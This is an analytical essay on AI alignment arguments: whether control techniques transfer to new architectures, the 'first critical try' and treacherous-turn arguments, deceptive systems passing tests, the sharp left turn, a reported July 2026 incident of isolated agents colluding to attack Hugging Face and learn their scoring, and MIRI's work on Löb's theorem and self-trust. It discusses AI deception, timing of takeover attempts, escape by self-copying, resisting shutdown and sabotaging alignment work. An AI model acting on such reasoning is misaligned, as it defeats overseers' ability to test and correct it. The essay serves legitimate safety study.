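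A main reason for optimism in *The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment*, a post on LessWrong, is that language models can talk, and know a great deal about human values, long before they are capable of taking over, so people can ask them for help. The post considers this order lucky. A different kind of AI could become good at pursuing goals before it had learned much about people. *Foom & Doom 2* predicts that the brain-like AGI it describes would use its knowledge of people, like any other knowledge, as a means to its goals.

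Some researchers have nevertheless become much more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough. In January 2026, before the summer's incidents, David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British research agency, lowered his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment makes no further progress. These are informed opinions, not measurements, and insofar as they rest on the good behaviour of language models, they might not apply to whatever comes next.

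### If dangerous AI is not a language model

In a post from early 2026, Hua assumes that the first AI able to take over the world is not a language model, and asks whether present alignment research would still reduce the danger. He defines a language model as a system that first learns from a large amount of data about the world, not necessarily text alone, and then goes through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The alternatives he considers include systems that gain most of their ability by updating a memory, hybrids that rely on symbolic reasoning, and large groups of agents that together are far more capable than any single member.

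He was surprised by how much research could transfer directly. The table applies the grades to his main examples.

| Control technique or research method | Grade | What the new system must be like |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of behaviour, such as tests for dangerous abilities or scheming | Reapplication | People can give it tasks and watch what it does |
| Training a model to confess its misdeeds | Reapplication | Training can change what it reports |
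| Deliberately training a flaw into a model to study it | Reapplication | People can train in a flaw of their choice |
| Breaking internal activity into a few active components | Cheap repair | It uses only a small part of its knowledge at a time |
| Translating internal activity into English | Cheap repair or new ideas | Its internal representations resemble those of language models |
| Reading the chain of thought | New object or evidence | It writes out its reasoning, which it may not do |

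Hua argues that a general system doesn't need everything it knows for any one task, so only a few of its internal components should matter at a time, whatever the architecture. Researchers who study those components would have to adapt their tools, but they could keep the basic method and some of the fixes they have found for its flaws. He is less confident about steering a system by altering its internal activity, because he knows of no principled reason why that should carry over to a new architecture. Translating that activity into English depends on the hypothesis that different AIs trained on the same world come to represent it in similar ways.

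Research on deliberately flawed models mainly gives researchers experiments to repeat on new kinds of AI. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* discusses Anthropic's finding that steps to reduce reward hacking in language models also reduced other bad behaviour, such as deception and sabotage. Researchers could give a new kind of AI the same opportunities to cheat and see whether reducing reward hacking still reduces the other behaviour. They would keep the question and the test environments even if the answer was different.

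For this argument, Hua explicitly assumes that the new systems are at least as powerful as present language models but not wildly superhuman, and that people can train them to do specific things. The limit on their power leaves out the threshold argument. The assumption about training excludes systems that would break RLHF most directly, so his conclusion is strongest for the kinds of AI that least threaten present techniques.

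His own main counterpoint is that a new kind of AI might generalise differently. Suppose a test for flattery catches 90% of the language models that flatter people and wrongly flags 5% of those that don't. If 20% of models are flatterers, a flagged model has an 82% chance of being one. Now suppose that in a new kind of AI, 20% of systems are still flatterers, but the same test flags half of the flatterers and half of the others. A flagged system then has a 20% chance of being a flatterer, the same as before the test, so the laboratory learns nothing from the result.

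To find out whether the test still worked, researchers would need systems they already knew were flatterers. They could train some, but a flaw put in on purpose may differ from one that develops by itself, and the difference may be larger in an unfamiliar kind of AI. The procedure is easy to reapply, but interpreting the results could require new ideas. Hua thinks it is hard to know in advance how likely such failures are. The hypothesis of similar representations offers some hope, but a new kind of AI could also be better at noticing tests and behaving well during them.

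Present research could also help indirectly, because language models will probably take part in building their successors. A trustworthy language model could monitor a new system, search it for flaws or do some of the research needed to align it, even if no technique for controlling language models worked on the new system. A model with bad goals could sabotage the same work. Hua adds that, besides avoiding sabotage, a language model has to do its best on tasks that are hard to check and must not claim success too early.

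More useful language models might also help people build the new systems faster, which Hua regards as mostly a familiar downside of alignment research. A bigger problem is that the indirect route offers little if the new AI comes from a group that hardly uses language models, or arrives before those models can do alignment research that people have reason to trust.

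## The argument from a threshold of ability

The threshold argument is about systems far more capable than people, which Hua's assessment left out. It applies even if developers keep building AI as they do now.

The argument has three premises:

1. Powerful systems have options that weak ones lack, which may include taking control away from people.
2. Good behaviour in a system that lacks those options is weak evidence about how it would behave if it had them.
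3. Nobody can safely test a system that really has them, because people might not recover from a failure.

If all three are true, the first real test of a control technique may also be the last.

### Options that only powerful systems have

MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of difficulties that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022, gives examples of such options. A system might get onto the internet without permission and pay someone to assemble dangerous molecular machinery, or build something smarter than itself on computers it hacks. Yudkowsky calls the first use of such a system the "first critical try", because he expects a failure to kill everyone. He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would work out within a hundred years which ideas succeed, so he doesn't claim that the problem is impossible.

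In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) describes the dangerous state more exactly as a "decisive strategic advantage", which an AI has if its attempt to kill or disempower all humans would succeed. A group of AIs can also have this advantage if its members can coordinate. Even without coordination, many AIs might seek power separately, faster than people can stop them. For example, one AI might escape and copy itself onto servers in one country, and another might do the same elsewhere without knowing about the first. If the escapes happen six months apart, people may have regained control in between, but they have much less chance if the escapes are days apart.

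Whether an AI has a decisive advantage therefore depends on the world's defences as well as on the AI. Carlsmith thinks we should try to prevent any single AI from getting one, by spreading power widely and improving defensive technology. If that worked, the first premise would be false for any single AI. But people may need AIs to defend them against other AIs, and the defenders and attackers could then have a decisive advantage together if they chose to cooperate. Carlsmith finds this shared advantage harder to avoid.

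### Ten thousand good results

Arbital's *Context disaster* compares testing an AI to drawing balls from a barrel. Let each ball in Barrel A be something a model does in testing, and let the red balls be harmful actions. A laboratory draws 10,000 balls at random and none is red. If the true share of red balls is p, this happens with probability

(1 − p)^10,000.

The probability falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003, so the laboratory can be 95% confident that less than 0.03% of the balls are red.

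That bound applies only to Barrel A. Let Barrel B hold what the model would do with options it never had in testing. Even if every ball in Barrel B were red, the laboratory would have seen the same 10,000 results. To say anything about Barrel B, the laboratory has to assume something that links the two barrels. If it assumes that harmful actions are at most ten times as common in B, the bound for B is 0.3%. If they could be a thousand times as common, the bound is 30%, and beyond a factor of about 3,300 there is no bound. Running ten times as many tests would make each bound ten times tighter, but the laboratory can't learn the factor from tests on Barrel A.

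Even the bound for Barrel A is too loose if a single failure is fatal. At a rate of 0.03%, the next 10,000 draws would have a 95% chance of including at least one red ball.

None of this proves that more capable systems will behave differently from less capable ones. As Arbital points out, nobody thinks electrons might have had a different mass before 2017 just because the measurements were made in different years. The threshold argument needs a specific reason to expect a system's behaviour to change as it becomes more capable.

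### Reasons for behaviour to change

A system's behaviour can change when it gains new options, even if its goal stays the same. Suppose developers train an AI to make people smile. At first it can only do this by being useful, which produces ten smiles an hour. Then it gets robot fingers that can stretch people's faces into smiles, which produce a hundred an hour. An AI that maximises smiles will switch to the fingers, although its goal has not changed. If the developers forbid this, the AI may later discover that it can make people smile by giving them heroin, because the developers blocked one method without correcting the goal.

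Another reason is that the AI may deceive its developers. It may work out that they would change its goal if it ever gave anyone heroin. It can then produce more smiles in the long run by behaving well until nobody can stop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a "treacherous turn".

Arbital separates these cases by what people and the AI expect while the AI is still weak. Let V be the value to us of the outcome, with V = 0 if nobody ever runs the AI.

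| Case | What people expect early on | What the AI expects early on | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New options | V > 0 | V > 0 | V < 0 |
| Treacherous turn | V > 0 | V < 0 | V < 0 |

The difference matters for control techniques that look for bad intentions. Reading an AI's reasoning could reveal a treacherous turn that it is already planning, but in the case of new options there is no plan to find yet.

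Arbital also describes failures that come from extra computation alone. For example, an AI might weigh each possible effect of its actions by size and probability. This could work well while the AI considers only ordinary possibilities. With more computing power, it might also consider very strange ones, and tiny probabilities of enormous effects could then dominate its decisions.

### What a deceiver's good behaviour is worth

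The philosopher John Danaher objected that developers could test an AI rigorously in a constrained environment and release it only if it proved friendly. Yudkowsky, in a reply that Arbital quotes, compares this to testing a stranger who is supposed to hand over a billion dollars on Wednesday but could steal ten billion instead. Asking the stranger for five-dollar bills on Tuesday doesn't help, because an honest person and a con man would both hand them over.

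If 10% of systems are deceptive and honest ones pass every test, the value of 10,000 tests depends on how often a deceptive system fails one.

| Slips by a deceptive system | Chance that it passes all 10,000 tests | Chance that a system that passed is deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 10% |
| 1 test in 100,000 | 90% | 9.1% |
| 1 test in 10,000 | 37% | 3.9% |
| 1 test in 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.0005% |

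A laboratory's tests are extremely good evidence of whether a system is deceptive if a deceptive system slips once in a thousand tests, but they are no evidence if it never slips. The threshold argument therefore works only if deceptive systems become very reliable at deception before people catch one. Sam Marks, an alignment researcher, doubts this. In a comment quoted in the discussion of *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, he suggests that AIs may try to deceive us before they can do it competently, which would give people some chances to learn.

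Danaher also worried that Yudkowsky's position makes every experiment useless. Yudkowsky accepts that a strategic AI's short-term outward behaviour can't provide strong evidence about it. But he allows for other evidence, such as a permanent record of the AI's thoughts that includes its first intention to hide them.

### The sharp left turn and evolution

Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), predicts that AI will at some point become able to solve problems far outside its training, and that its good behaviour won't extend as far as its new abilities. He calls this a "sharp left turn". To illustrate, he imagines a laboratory whose systems follow instructions in plain English, let designated people remove them from games, and answer moral questions correctly. He expects some of this training to survive the turn. A system that has learned not to convince itself that bad situations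 are unlikely will probably keep that habit, but one that has learned to accept being shut down will start to resist.

His reason is that accurate beliefs and good planning are useful for almost any goal, so training of many kinds improves both. Training doesn't pull a system towards our goals in the same way. *AGI Ruin* says that reality "hits back" at wrong predictions, but training doesn't correct a wrong goal that produces the right behaviour in every training case. Accepting shutdown also conflicts with most goals a system might have, because it can't pursue them once it is switched off.

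The main evidence for this is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on more of their genes, including through relatives, but it gave them hunger and sexual desire rather than a wish to spread their genes. Those drives worked well until people became clever enough to invent contraception, and by then even people who understood evolution had no interest in maximising their genetic success. Yudkowsky adds that the connection between people's drives and their genetic success survived farming and broke only with a later burst of technology.

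Soares reports several replies: AI developers can plan ahead, unlike natural selection; humans may not have risen so far above the evolutionary trend; and the human advantage may have come from culture, which would make it a poor model for what happens next in AI. Quintin Pope, a critic of the analogy, has made an argument similar to the last of these. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. Once people could teach each other on a large scale, each generation could start from what earlier ones had learned, and human abilities grew much faster than genes could change. Language models already start from an enormous store of human knowledge, so they may not make a comparable jump.

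Differences in speed also weaken the analogy. The contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960, so natural selection has had fewer than three human generations to respond to it. A laboratory that noticed a similar problem in a model could start retraining it the same week. Evolution is therefore a better guide to cases where an AI's abilities grow faster than developers can correct it, or where the AI prevents the correction. Soares grants that people who foresee the difficulty have a better chance than natural selection had. He and Yudkowsky also rely on a single example of general intelligence. Yudkowsky acknowledges this but thinks it would be foolish to ignore the only example we have.

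Some researchers claim the opposite, that alignment generalises further than ability. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* reviews both claims, reaches a mostly pessimistic conclusion, and traces part of the disagreement to assumptions about how much people supervise the AI. If the outcome depends on supervision, the same learning algorithm could be fairly safe when people correct it often and dangerous when it learns on its own for months.

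### Before and after

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares rely most on the claim that a safe test is impossible. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, from the book's online resources, divides AI development into a period before an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone or resist attempts to change it, and a period after, when it could do so if it wanted to. People have to align the AI in the first period, and the alignment has to hold in the second.

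Their example is a plan to make your colleague Bob the dictator of your country. You could first make him the mock dictator of a town and see whether he abuses his position. But the townspeople can still beat Bob up and refuse him the real job, so his good behaviour there is little evidence of what he would do with an army.

A laboratory could try to fake the important option, for instance by convincing an AI that it controls a weapon. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if an AI believes this, people can still fool it. Being told about a weapon is also different from building one and understanding it in detail. With a good enough theory of how AIs think, the laboratory might be able to imitate the real situation closely, but the theory itself would be untested in that situation.

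They compare the problem with Newton's mechanics, which made excellent predictions for centuries but fails near the speed of light. For a satellite moving at 8 kilometres per second, Newton's formula for momentum is wrong by less than one part in a billion. At 90% of the speed of light, it gives less than half the true value. Before anyone had worked out relativity, scientists could have had a great deal of evidence that a delivery to another star would succeed, even though it was certain to fail. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury.

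The example also suggests how people might cross such a gap. The error in Newton's formula for momentum is about 0.005% at 1% of the speed of light, 0.5% at 10%, and 4.6% at 30%. Engineers who could launch a series of faster and faster probes would see the error grow long before the important delivery, but they would have no such warning if they made only one launch, at 90% of the speed of light. So a lot depends on whether AI developers can take intermediate steps and see the errors at each one.

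In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith accepts that nobody can safely and directly test whether an AI would reject a real chance to take over. But he thinks this problem, on its own, "might not be so difficult". He is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him, although his friend has never had the chance, and he notes that engineers got the moon landing right on the first safety-critical try. An AI also needs to behave well only in the dangerous situations it will actually encounter, not in every one we can imagine.

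The difficulty comes from what makes AI different from the friend. Carlsmith lists five further problems:

- People may be unable to judge whether an AI behaved well, even in a safe test.
- They may be able to recognise bad behaviour but not get rid of it, as with the tricks that still make models ignore their safety training.
- Some situations are hard to create in advance, such as a world in which someone has just cured cancer.
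- The AI may deliberately interfere with their evidence.
- They can't easily see how it reaches its decisions.

Carlsmith considers deliberate interference conceptually the hardest problem. If an AI isn't hiding anything, researchers can study how its behaviour changes across safe situations and use what they learn to predict its behaviour in dangerous ones. They can run far more experiments on an AI than psychologists can run on people, and other AIs can help. Carlsmith doesn't claim this will be enough, because it requires a mature science of how AI generalises, which nobody has yet. But on his account, the lack of a safe test is a reason to develop that science and doesn't show that alignment will fail.

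Mistakes in his five areas also have very different consequences. If developers accidentally reward an AI for cheating on a task, the AI might learn to cheat without ever trying to take over the world. If an AI is already trying to take over and successfully hides it, developers have almost no room for error.

### Gradual progress and repeated tests

Christiano accepts that there may be a first critical try, but he thinks researchers can learn a lot from failures before it. Google DeepMind's 2025 approach to AGI safety also relies on learning from earlier systems. It assumes approximate continuity, roughly meaning that abilities won't jump suddenly as developers add computing power and research effort. If that holds, a laboratory can test its control techniques on each generation of systems and repair them for the next.

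An alignment researcher in the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* rewrites the story of Bob to make the same point. In his version, many generations of Bobs start as interns, become managers, and perhaps govern a town and then a province before anyone puts them in charge of a country. He thinks it very unlikely that every Bob could hide his intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else, and he expects increasingly large failures along the way. He also doubts that a control technique could work one day and fail completely after another 16 hours of training, as he takes the book's story to suggest.

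His opponents reply that gradual progress doesn't remove the gap. No matter how many times people improve their monitoring after a failure, the latest version hasn't been tested on an AI that could take over.

How many useful tests people get depends partly on how much ability AI gains with each generation. Suppose that a contest between an AI and the world's defences follows the Elo formula that Engels and colleagues used for their oversight games. An AI rated 800 points below the defences would have about a 1% chance of taking over if it tried, rising to 9% at 400 points below and 91% at 400 points above. If each generation gains 100 points, there are 11 generations between the 1% and 91% levels, but there are none if a single generation gains 1,200 points.

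Small steps don't help unless a misaligned AI reveals itself while it is still likely to fail. Suppose an AI cares only about eventually taking over and thinks it has a 50% chance if it waits. It then has no reason to try until its immediate chance is above 50%. But if developers are about to replace it with a model that has different goals, its chance if it waits might be only 5%. It would then try once its immediate chance reached 6%, and 94% of such attempts would fail, giving people a very clear warning. Frequent replacement could therefore make early warnings more likely, provided that each new model doesn't share the old one's goals. One participant in the discussion asks what would happen if every scheming AI were equally happy for another one to take over. An early model could then behave well and leave the takeover to its successors.

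The participant was replying to the researcher, who didn't expect a model to lie in wait for a later generation. The researcher thought that a tendency to act covertly would change gradually between generations, so people could notice it well before AI became superintelligent. That may be true, but it is a separate assumption from the one that abilities improve gradually. Abilities could improve gradually while the tendency stayed hidden until acting on it became useful.

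Anthropic's safety strategy in *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) also depends on catching problems early. Its top priority is safeguards that let developers notice and correct a misaligned model, even if they can't yet align models reliably. This seems sensible for early AGI, and it works as long as at least one safeguard detects the problem while developers can still correct it.

Developers could notice a problem and still fail to fix it, though, in two ways that more warnings wouldn't prevent. *AGI Ruin* predicts that training an AI not to take over in a toy setting will produce a superficial patch, which will break when a much more capable AI thinks in new ways. Arbital adds that a strict safety test might reject every system that developers know how to build, and that after enough frustration, somebody would probably lower the standard.

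*AGI Ruin* says plainly that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems. Yudkowsky's defenders in the discussion of *Irretrievability* say his question has always been whether researchers will learn *enough* before the critical try. People have often described the dispute as one about whether researchers can learn *anything* before then, and Christiano accused Yudkowsky of sometimes arguing as if they couldn't. On the defenders' reading, the two sides disagree about how much of what works on weak systems will still work on dangerous ones. One participant notes that we can't determine how much from the impossibility of a retry or from historical analogies.

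### The incidents of July 2026

In August 2026 the research organisation METR reported on the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face that July. Hundreds of agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated and joined the attack, apparently to learn how their evaluation was scored.

Someone who expects gradual progress can treat this as the kind of warning the researcher in the discussion predicted. The failure was serious, but people survived it, investigated it and could change their methods before building more capable systems. The failure also shows that agents willing to break rules don't always wait until they can win.

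Supporters of the threshold argument can reply that these agents had no realistic chance of taking over the world, so they had little to gain by waiting for such a chance. Fixes that work on them may fail on a system that does have one. If isolation failed against agents at this level, it is also hard to have much confidence that it would contain stronger ones.

Both sides expected failures of roughly this kind, so the incident shouldn't move anyone far from one side to the other. It is stronger evidence against the view that AI would not seriously misbehave until it was nearly able to take over.

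### Which versions name a capability state

To make a precise argument, one has to specify what a future system can do and which assumption of a control technique this ability makes false. Versions of the threshold argument meet this requirement to different degrees.

| Version | What the system can do | Assumption at risk |
|---|---|---|
| New options | Reach its goal in ways that its training never covered | Training covers the options that matter |
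| Treacherous turn | Predict its developers' reactions and hide its aims from them | Behaviour in tests reflects the system's aims |
| First critical try | For example, build something smarter than itself on hacked computers | People can recover from a failure |
| Sharp left turn | Master subjects such as physics and psychology well enough to threaten the world | Training to accept shutdown still works |
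| Before and after | Kill everyone if it tries | Tests include the option that matters |

Yudkowsky's examples of critical tries are quite specific, but they describe when a failure would be fatal, not when a control technique would start to fail. A system might be able to hack thousands of computers long before, or long after, it learned to manipulate its raters. If the technique fails long before systems become dangerous, people may have years to repair it, and if it fails long after, the first dangerously capable systems may be safe enough to help with the repair. The catastrophe Yudkowsky describes happens only if the failure stays hidden until the system is dangerous.

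He gives two reasons to expect this. First, he thinks a rapid gain in ability would break many assumptions at once. Second, he suggests that if deception appears about halfway through the sequence of alignment problems, around half of them will appear after it. He offers the halfway point as a guess, because nobody has a list of the problems or knows what order they will come in.

Soares names training methods that he expects to fail and explains why, but he is much less definite about his threshold. He says he might change his mind if AI passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, though he can describe those levels only as ones he hopes to recognise when he sees them. He admits that this is inconvenient, since people who doubt him now may go on doubting him until it is too late. This vagueness also means that a laboratory can't use his prediction to decide which of next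 year's models to worry about.

The treacherous turn is much easier to investigate because it requires several abilities that researchers can study separately. The system must recognise when people are testing it, predict what they would do if they saw its real aims, behave as they want, and keep this up until it has a better opportunity. Researchers can already measure the first ability in existing models. A system with all four would make behavioural tests unreliable even if it were far from able to take over the world, so a laboratory could have reason to change its methods well before any critical try.

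## A disputed example: systems that reason about themselves

The comment on Arbital singles out the worry that we don't understand how a system can reason about itself. Unlike the treacherous turn, this worry doesn't yet come with a list of abilities to look for. An AI that rewrites itself or builds a successor has to decide whether to trust the result. MIRI considered this a basic open problem, and Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* includes it in MIRI's research agenda alongside decision theory and reasoning under logical uncertainty.

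### What Löb's theorem rules out

A formal proof system T has axioms, which are the statements it starts from, and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A proof is a list of statements in which each is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a computer can check it line by line. Proofs are strings of symbols, which numbers can encode, so if T can handle ordinary arithmetic, it can also express statements about its own proofs. We write □P for the statement "T proves P".

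People who rely on T believe □P → P ("if T proves P, then P") for every P. By Löb's theorem, T itself proves □P → P only when it also proves P.

The simplest case is P = "1 = 2". Since 1 = 2 is false, □P → P amounts to the claim that T never proves 1 = 2, which means that T is consistent. Gödel had already shown that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. The general theorem follows from his result:

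1. Suppose T proves □P → P.
2. Add "P is false" to T as an axiom, and call the larger system T*.
3. T* proves that T doesn't prove P, because otherwise P would be true.
4. If T doesn't prove P, adding "P is false" creates no contradiction. So T* proves that T* is consistent.
5. By Gödel's result, T* must then be inconsistent. "P is false" therefore contradicts T, which means that T proves P.

### An agent and its successor

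*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) applied this to agents that act only on proofs. Such an agent takes an action b only if it has a proof in T that b achieves its goal G, written b → G. One possible action is to build a second agent with the same goal and rule. "Tiling" refers to the pattern that would result if each agent approved another like itself.

As an illustration, let G be that a greenhouse stays above freezing overnight. The first agent has to leave at dusk, and its successor will choose a heater setting at midnight. The first agent would like to reason as follows:

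1. The successor will use setting b only if □(b → G).
2. If □(b → G), then b → G.
3. So whatever setting the successor uses, the greenhouse will stay above freezing.

The first agent can establish step 1 by reading the successor's code. But step 2 has the form □P → P, so T proves it only for settings that T already proves will work. The agent also can't rule out the bad settings by proving that its successor will never find a proof for them, since that would prove that T is consistent.

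So the first agent has to check every choice its successor might make. This is feasible for three heater settings, but 40 yes-or-no decisions allow about 1.1 trillion sequences. Checking every choice also defeats the purpose of having a successor that makes better decisions. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) concentrates on this case, where an agent has to reason reliably about future versions far more intelligent than itself. The first agent can't predict what they will do, so it has to base any trust on more general facts about how they choose.

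One way around the obstacle is to use a series of increasingly strong systems. Let T₁ be T plus the axioms "if T proves P, then P" for every P, let T₂ add the same axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₅ can trust a successor that uses T₄, which can trust one that uses T₃. The designers could start at T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ and allow a million steps. But every successor has to reason in a weaker system than its maker, which is strange if each successor is meant to be an improvement. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle but thought they had only partly solved the underlying puzzle.

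Too much trust causes a different failure, which MIRI researchers called the procrastination paradox. An agent wants a button to be pressed eventually, and each day it can press the button or leave it to tomorrow's version of itself. If the agent can trust whatever tomorrow's version would prove, it can conclude that the button will get pressed anyway and do nothing today. Every later version reasons the same way, so the button never gets pressed.

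### Trust without proof

People usually act without proof that their plans will work, and an AI might be able to do the same. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. Each probability is treated as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The paper's criterion for good reasoning is, roughly, that no efficiently computable trading strategy with limited losses can make unlimited profits at these prices. For example, if nobody can efficiently predict the later digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" should settle near ten cents.

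From this criterion they proved that the reasoner learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. The proof needs a careful definition of trust because, as *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) points out, the obvious one fails. Under that definition, a reasoner that learns it will give X a probability of at least 50% tomorrow should give X at least 50% today. This is wrong when X is the sentence "tomorrow I will give X less than 50%", because learning that tomorrow's probability will be at least 50% shows that X is false. The result that holds gives today's reasoner only limited-precision access to tomorrow's probabilities.

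Logical induction partly explains how a system can trust its own reasoning, but Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. It uses computation inefficiently, its guarantees may take extremely long to apply, and it doesn't make decisions.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines trust in terms of decisions. An agent trusts another agent, such as its own later self, if it wouldn't prefer to modify that agent when given the chance. The agents in the paper maximise expected value instead of looking for proofs. Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, so it isn't an obstacle here, but agents can still have reasons to distrust themselves.

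In one example, an agent presses a red or green button, forgets its choice, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing for one of each. If it thinks its other choice is red with probability q, its expected payoff is 10(1 − q) dollars for green and 5q dollars for red. So it presses red whenever q is above 2/3, even though pressing green twice pays more. An agent that makes its choices separately in this way would have good reason to rewrite itself.

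Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, given several assumptions that rule out such traps. Some of these assumptions are very strong. Each modification can change the agent's response to only one situation, and the agent must not underestimate how good its later choice will be, even before it knows what that choice is. They compare this last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you find it. They also say that theorems of this sort are still far from yielding much practical advice.

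### Who has to solve the problem

In his post on stable self-improvement, which Arbital reproduces, Christiano argues that none of this has to be solved in advance. He imagines an AI that shares our values and estimates any quantity as well as we do. One such quantity is how good the world would be with a certain successor in it. If the AI doesn't predictably overestimate or underestimate this, it will give the successor about the right weight.

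One reply is that self-improvement needs unusually high confidence because an AI may change itself so many times. To have a 90% chance of keeping its goals through a billion changes, it can accept only about a 1 in 10 billion chance of failure per change. Ordinary testing won't establish that the risk is that low, but a proof might. Christiano thinks the number of changes that matter is more like ten. Ten improvements of 30% each make a system nearly 14 times as efficient, and by then its successors will have made the earlier work obsolete. Over ten changes, an AI could accept a 1% chance of failure per change and still have about a 90% chance of keeping its goals.

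His main remaining worry is an error that gives the new system a reason to conceal it. He thinks this kind of error is much easier to avoid than errors in general, and that older versions could watch new ones at work. This answer is weaker if a deceptive system never makes a revealing mistake, as some versions of the threshold argument assume.

MIRI was less willing to leave the problem to machines. MIRI (2015) restricted its research to problems that people had to solve before they could safely delegate them, because it is difficult to trust an unreliable reasoner to design a reliable one. For example, an AI that wrongly rejects some valid form of reasoning might build successors that reject it too. Christiano doubts that such a mistake would last, since a system with the goal of accurate prediction will tend to adopt whatever reasoning achieves it. He adds that people trust themselves to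 the extent that their record supports it, without relying on an axiom that they should.

I find Christiano's argument convincing for the AI he describes, but his description assumes a lot, since an AI might be much better at building successors than at judging them. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) accepts that some AIs might be able to improve themselves without being able to recognise the risks. But it argues that AIs will more likely fear more capable systems, for many of the same reasons people do, and avoid building them.

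*The AI AI safety problem* (2020) draws a hopeful conclusion from a similar idea. It argues that if the first human-level AI is safe, it won't improve itself until it can keep its successors safe, so people have to solve the problem only once. This argument depends on the first AI sharing our goals. If it has other goals, its caution will protect those instead. Whatever its goals, a more reckless competitor might overtake it.

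### Applying the test

How well the case meets the six conditions depends on which control technique the critic has in mind. The table applies the conditions to the agents Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied and to a technique a laboratory might actually use, in which a trained AI approves its own successors.

| What the critic must show | Acting only on proofs | A trained AI approves its successors |
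|---|---|---|
| Technique and promise | The agent builds only successors that it can prove will serve its goal | The AI approves only successors that serve our goals |
| Assumption | It can find such proofs | It shares our goals and can judge a successor |
| Capability state | Successors make choices it can't work out in advance | It can build successors that it can't judge |
| The promise fails | No, because it builds nothing it can't prove safe | Yes, if it approves a bad successor |
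| The repair is costly | Disputed | Unknown |
| The state is likely and comes before the repair | No sign of it, since today's leading systems don't work this way | Plausible, but nobody has shown it |

For the agent that acts only on proofs, Löb's theorem shows exactly which assumption is false, and arguments about future AI are rarely that precise. But the failure it predicts is harmless in itself. The agent refuses to build its successor, and perhaps can't find a reason to keep running, but it doesn't build a dangerous successor. To argue that a catastrophe would follow, the critic has to add another assumption, such as that the designers get impatient and replace the rule with one that makes the agent too trusting.

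The trained AI could cause real harm, but Löb's theorem has almost nothing to do with that risk, because the AI isn't relying on proofs. The AI has to judge a system stronger than itself, so the laboratory faces the oversight problem again, with an AI as the judge. Researchers can measure this as before, for instance by planting flaws in candidate successors and counting how many of those successors the AI approves.

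The commenter expected a capability state to help determine what the problem is, and here it does. Once we describe a system that might cause harm, the question changes from whether it can prove its own reasoning sound to whether it can recognise a bad successor. Work on tiling could still help answer the second question. Demski and colleagues point out that their definition of trust also applies to people deciding whether to rely on an AI. But nobody has yet shown that a gap in the theory would make a particular system approve a successor it should have rejected.

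### Whether a gap in understanding is a warning

MIRI didn't think it had to describe a specific failure before studying logical uncertainty. Soares has explained that MIRI chose the topic because any system that reasons about the physical world has to deal with facts it hasn't had time to work out, and he expected a better understanding of this to help with many kinds of failure at once.

MIRI supports this view with the history of chess programs. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a machine couldn't play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer with unlimited time could play perfectly, and a practical program beat the world champion 46 years later. Someone with only Poe's understanding wasn't ready to write a chess program. This is a good reason to study foundations but weak evidence of danger, because someone with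 that little understanding would have produced no program at all. Soares himself has said that the most likely result of a serious flaw in an AGI design is that the system doesn't work.

Another of MIRI's examples is closer to what the critic needs. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that produces an oscillating signal. One solution turned parts of the circuit board into a radio receiver and picked up a signal from a nearby computer. They would have missed this possibility if they had tested their designs in a simulation without radio waves. The example shows that a search can succeed in ways its designers left out of their model, and that failures nobody has described do happen, but it doesn't connect those failures to self-reference.

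How much a gap in theory should worry us depends on how common such gaps are in technologies that turn out well. Suppose 20% of new technologies cause serious trouble, and all of those began with a large gap. If 90% of the harmless ones did too, learning of a gap raises the probability of trouble only from 20% to 22%. If 30% of them did, the probability rises to 45%. These figures are invented, but people have often built useful things, including neural networks, before understanding them, so the true effect may be closer to the smaller one. MIRI could reply that this record comes from technologies that people could repair after they failed, which might not be true of a very powerful AI. That would be a reason to worry more about a given probability of trouble, but not to raise the probability.

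Soares offers a better analogy from the early 1970s, when the C programming language was designed to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. This decision was still a major source of security flaws decades later. Nobody at the time could have described the later attacks in detail, but a critic could have warned that some programs would receive more text than they had room for, and that strangers might send it on purpose. That one-sentence warning would have been enough for programmers to find the code at risk.

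It seems fair to me to demand a description at that level, even for foundational work, if someone claims that the gap will lead to catastrophe or make other research useless. It would be unfair to demand a complete story of the catastrophe, or to demand any scenario before people may study the subject, since some of them are studying it to find one. MIRI's work on self-trust met a different standard by showing that a simple and attractive design doesn't work and explaining why. Anyone who uses that result as a warning about trained systems still has to say what those systems would get wrong.

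## Finding the development that would break a given technique

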